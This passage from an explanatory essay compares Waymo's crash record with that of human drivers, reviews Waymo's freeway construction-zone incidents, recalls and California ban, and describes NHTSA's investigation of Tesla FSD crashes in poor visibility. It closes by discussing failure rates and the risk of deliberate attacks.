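| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Its cars split their miles between the cities differently than human drivers did, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. At the human rate in each city, the same miles would have produced about 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

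Waymo also does better on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles, published by Waymo itself, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. The gaps were almost as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent cars that had modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles don't explain much of the advantage.

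Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. Companies reported no fatal robotaxi crashes in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. But *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one over 50 million miles. Waymo would need well over 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

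Good vision may explain only part of Waymo's advantage. Teoh told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. A careful driver with mediocre eyesight could well have fewer crashes than an average driver with perfect eyesight.

Single-vehicle crashes are probably the closest the data comes to a test of vision, since they include hitting poles, trees and other fixed objects. Waymo had 85% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that they made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But people also run off the road because they are drunk or asleep, so better vision may not explain the whole difference.

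Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests that driverless cars are very good at noticing a vehicle ahead and keeping their distance, which is a much narrower skill than understanding a scene.

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. They also left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo has since had some of its most serious problems on freeways.

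### Closed lanes and flooded roads

In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six incidents in Phoenix in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

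Waymo stopped driving on freeways and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. It also enabled remote staff to help more. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected cars had the update.

Just over four months later, on 5 November, three cars entered another active construction closure, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo issued a new recall covering 4,488 robotaxis after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo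 had no final fix. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Some of Waymo's other failures had little to do with detecting objects. The car in the April flood detected the water but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In other cases the cause is unclear. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them.

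A better image classifier would therefore have prevented only some of these incidents. Advocates of human-like vision could reply that seeing a scene as people do includes understanding that cones mark a closed lane and that a car should stop at deep water. On that broader definition, the incidents support their view that machines lack something important. But engineers could also fix many of these failures with better rules for what the car should do.

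### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

The evidence on Tesla points more directly to the cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. By July 2026, the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek, describes very similar conditions in all nine crashes, with sun glare, fog or airborne dust impairing the cameras.

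NHTSA demanded more information about an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us". The regulator believes the document may show that Tesla knew about weaknesses in relying only on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, reportedly acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

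A second sensor should help prevent crashes of this kind, although nobody has shown that radar would have prevented these. In a separate investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some of the reports were of cars driving through red lights, and radar would not have helped them see the colour of the light.

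### What a comparison of the two companies can show

Waymo's record shows that a system can have fewer crashes than people without solving general vision. It doesn't show whether Waymo's approach is safer than Tesla's, or how much the extra sensors contribute. Waymo owns and maintains its cars and chooses their roads, while Tesla's customers drive theirs wherever they like. Tesla's drivers also prevent some crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, so those mistakes never appear in the crash data.

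There is no comparable crash rate for Tesla either. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's large number of driver-assistance crash reports mainly to the size of its fleet, not necessarily to a higher risk per mile. A fair test of the sensors would need similar cars on the same roads, with radar and lidar switched off in half of them.

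The data also contain almost nothing about attacks. The recalls and investigations described here concern ordinary hazards such as weather, roadworks and traffic lights, with no sign that anyone was trying to fool a camera. This fits Gilmer's view that attackers have easier options, but it could also mean that few people have tried, and it doesn't show what would happen if they did.

### Rare situations and acceptable failure rates

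The construction zones illustrate an old objection to incremental work, that rare situations never run out. After engineers fix one kind of lane closure, the cars meet another. If each fix covers only situations engineers have already seen, a car without general vision will always be unprepared for something.

The reply is that safety requires a low failure rate, not a perfect system. If situation i arises fᵢ times per mile and causes a crash with probability qᵢ, the crash rate is

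Σ fᵢ × qᵢ.

The list of situations can be endless as long as this sum is small. Better vision lowers q, and keeping cars off difficult roads lowers f. Waymo's cars must have met many situations on city streets that nobody had planned for, and they still crashed about a third as often as people. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, criticises people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

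This is a good reply for natural change, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, as the seven that drove into closed lanes on 18 May did. Human drivers rarely fail together like that, so a few years without a major incident are weaker evidence of how bad the worst day might be for a robotaxi fleet than for human drivers.

The reply is much weaker against attackers, who can look for the situation with the highest q and then cause it often. The average crash rate in normal traffic doesn't limit the damage they could do. A company can respond once it notices an attack, but Waymo took more than two months after the first incident in Phoenix to begin updating its software for construction zones. It restricted its cars on the same day as the flood in April, so taking cars off the affected roads would probably be the fastest defence against a new attack.
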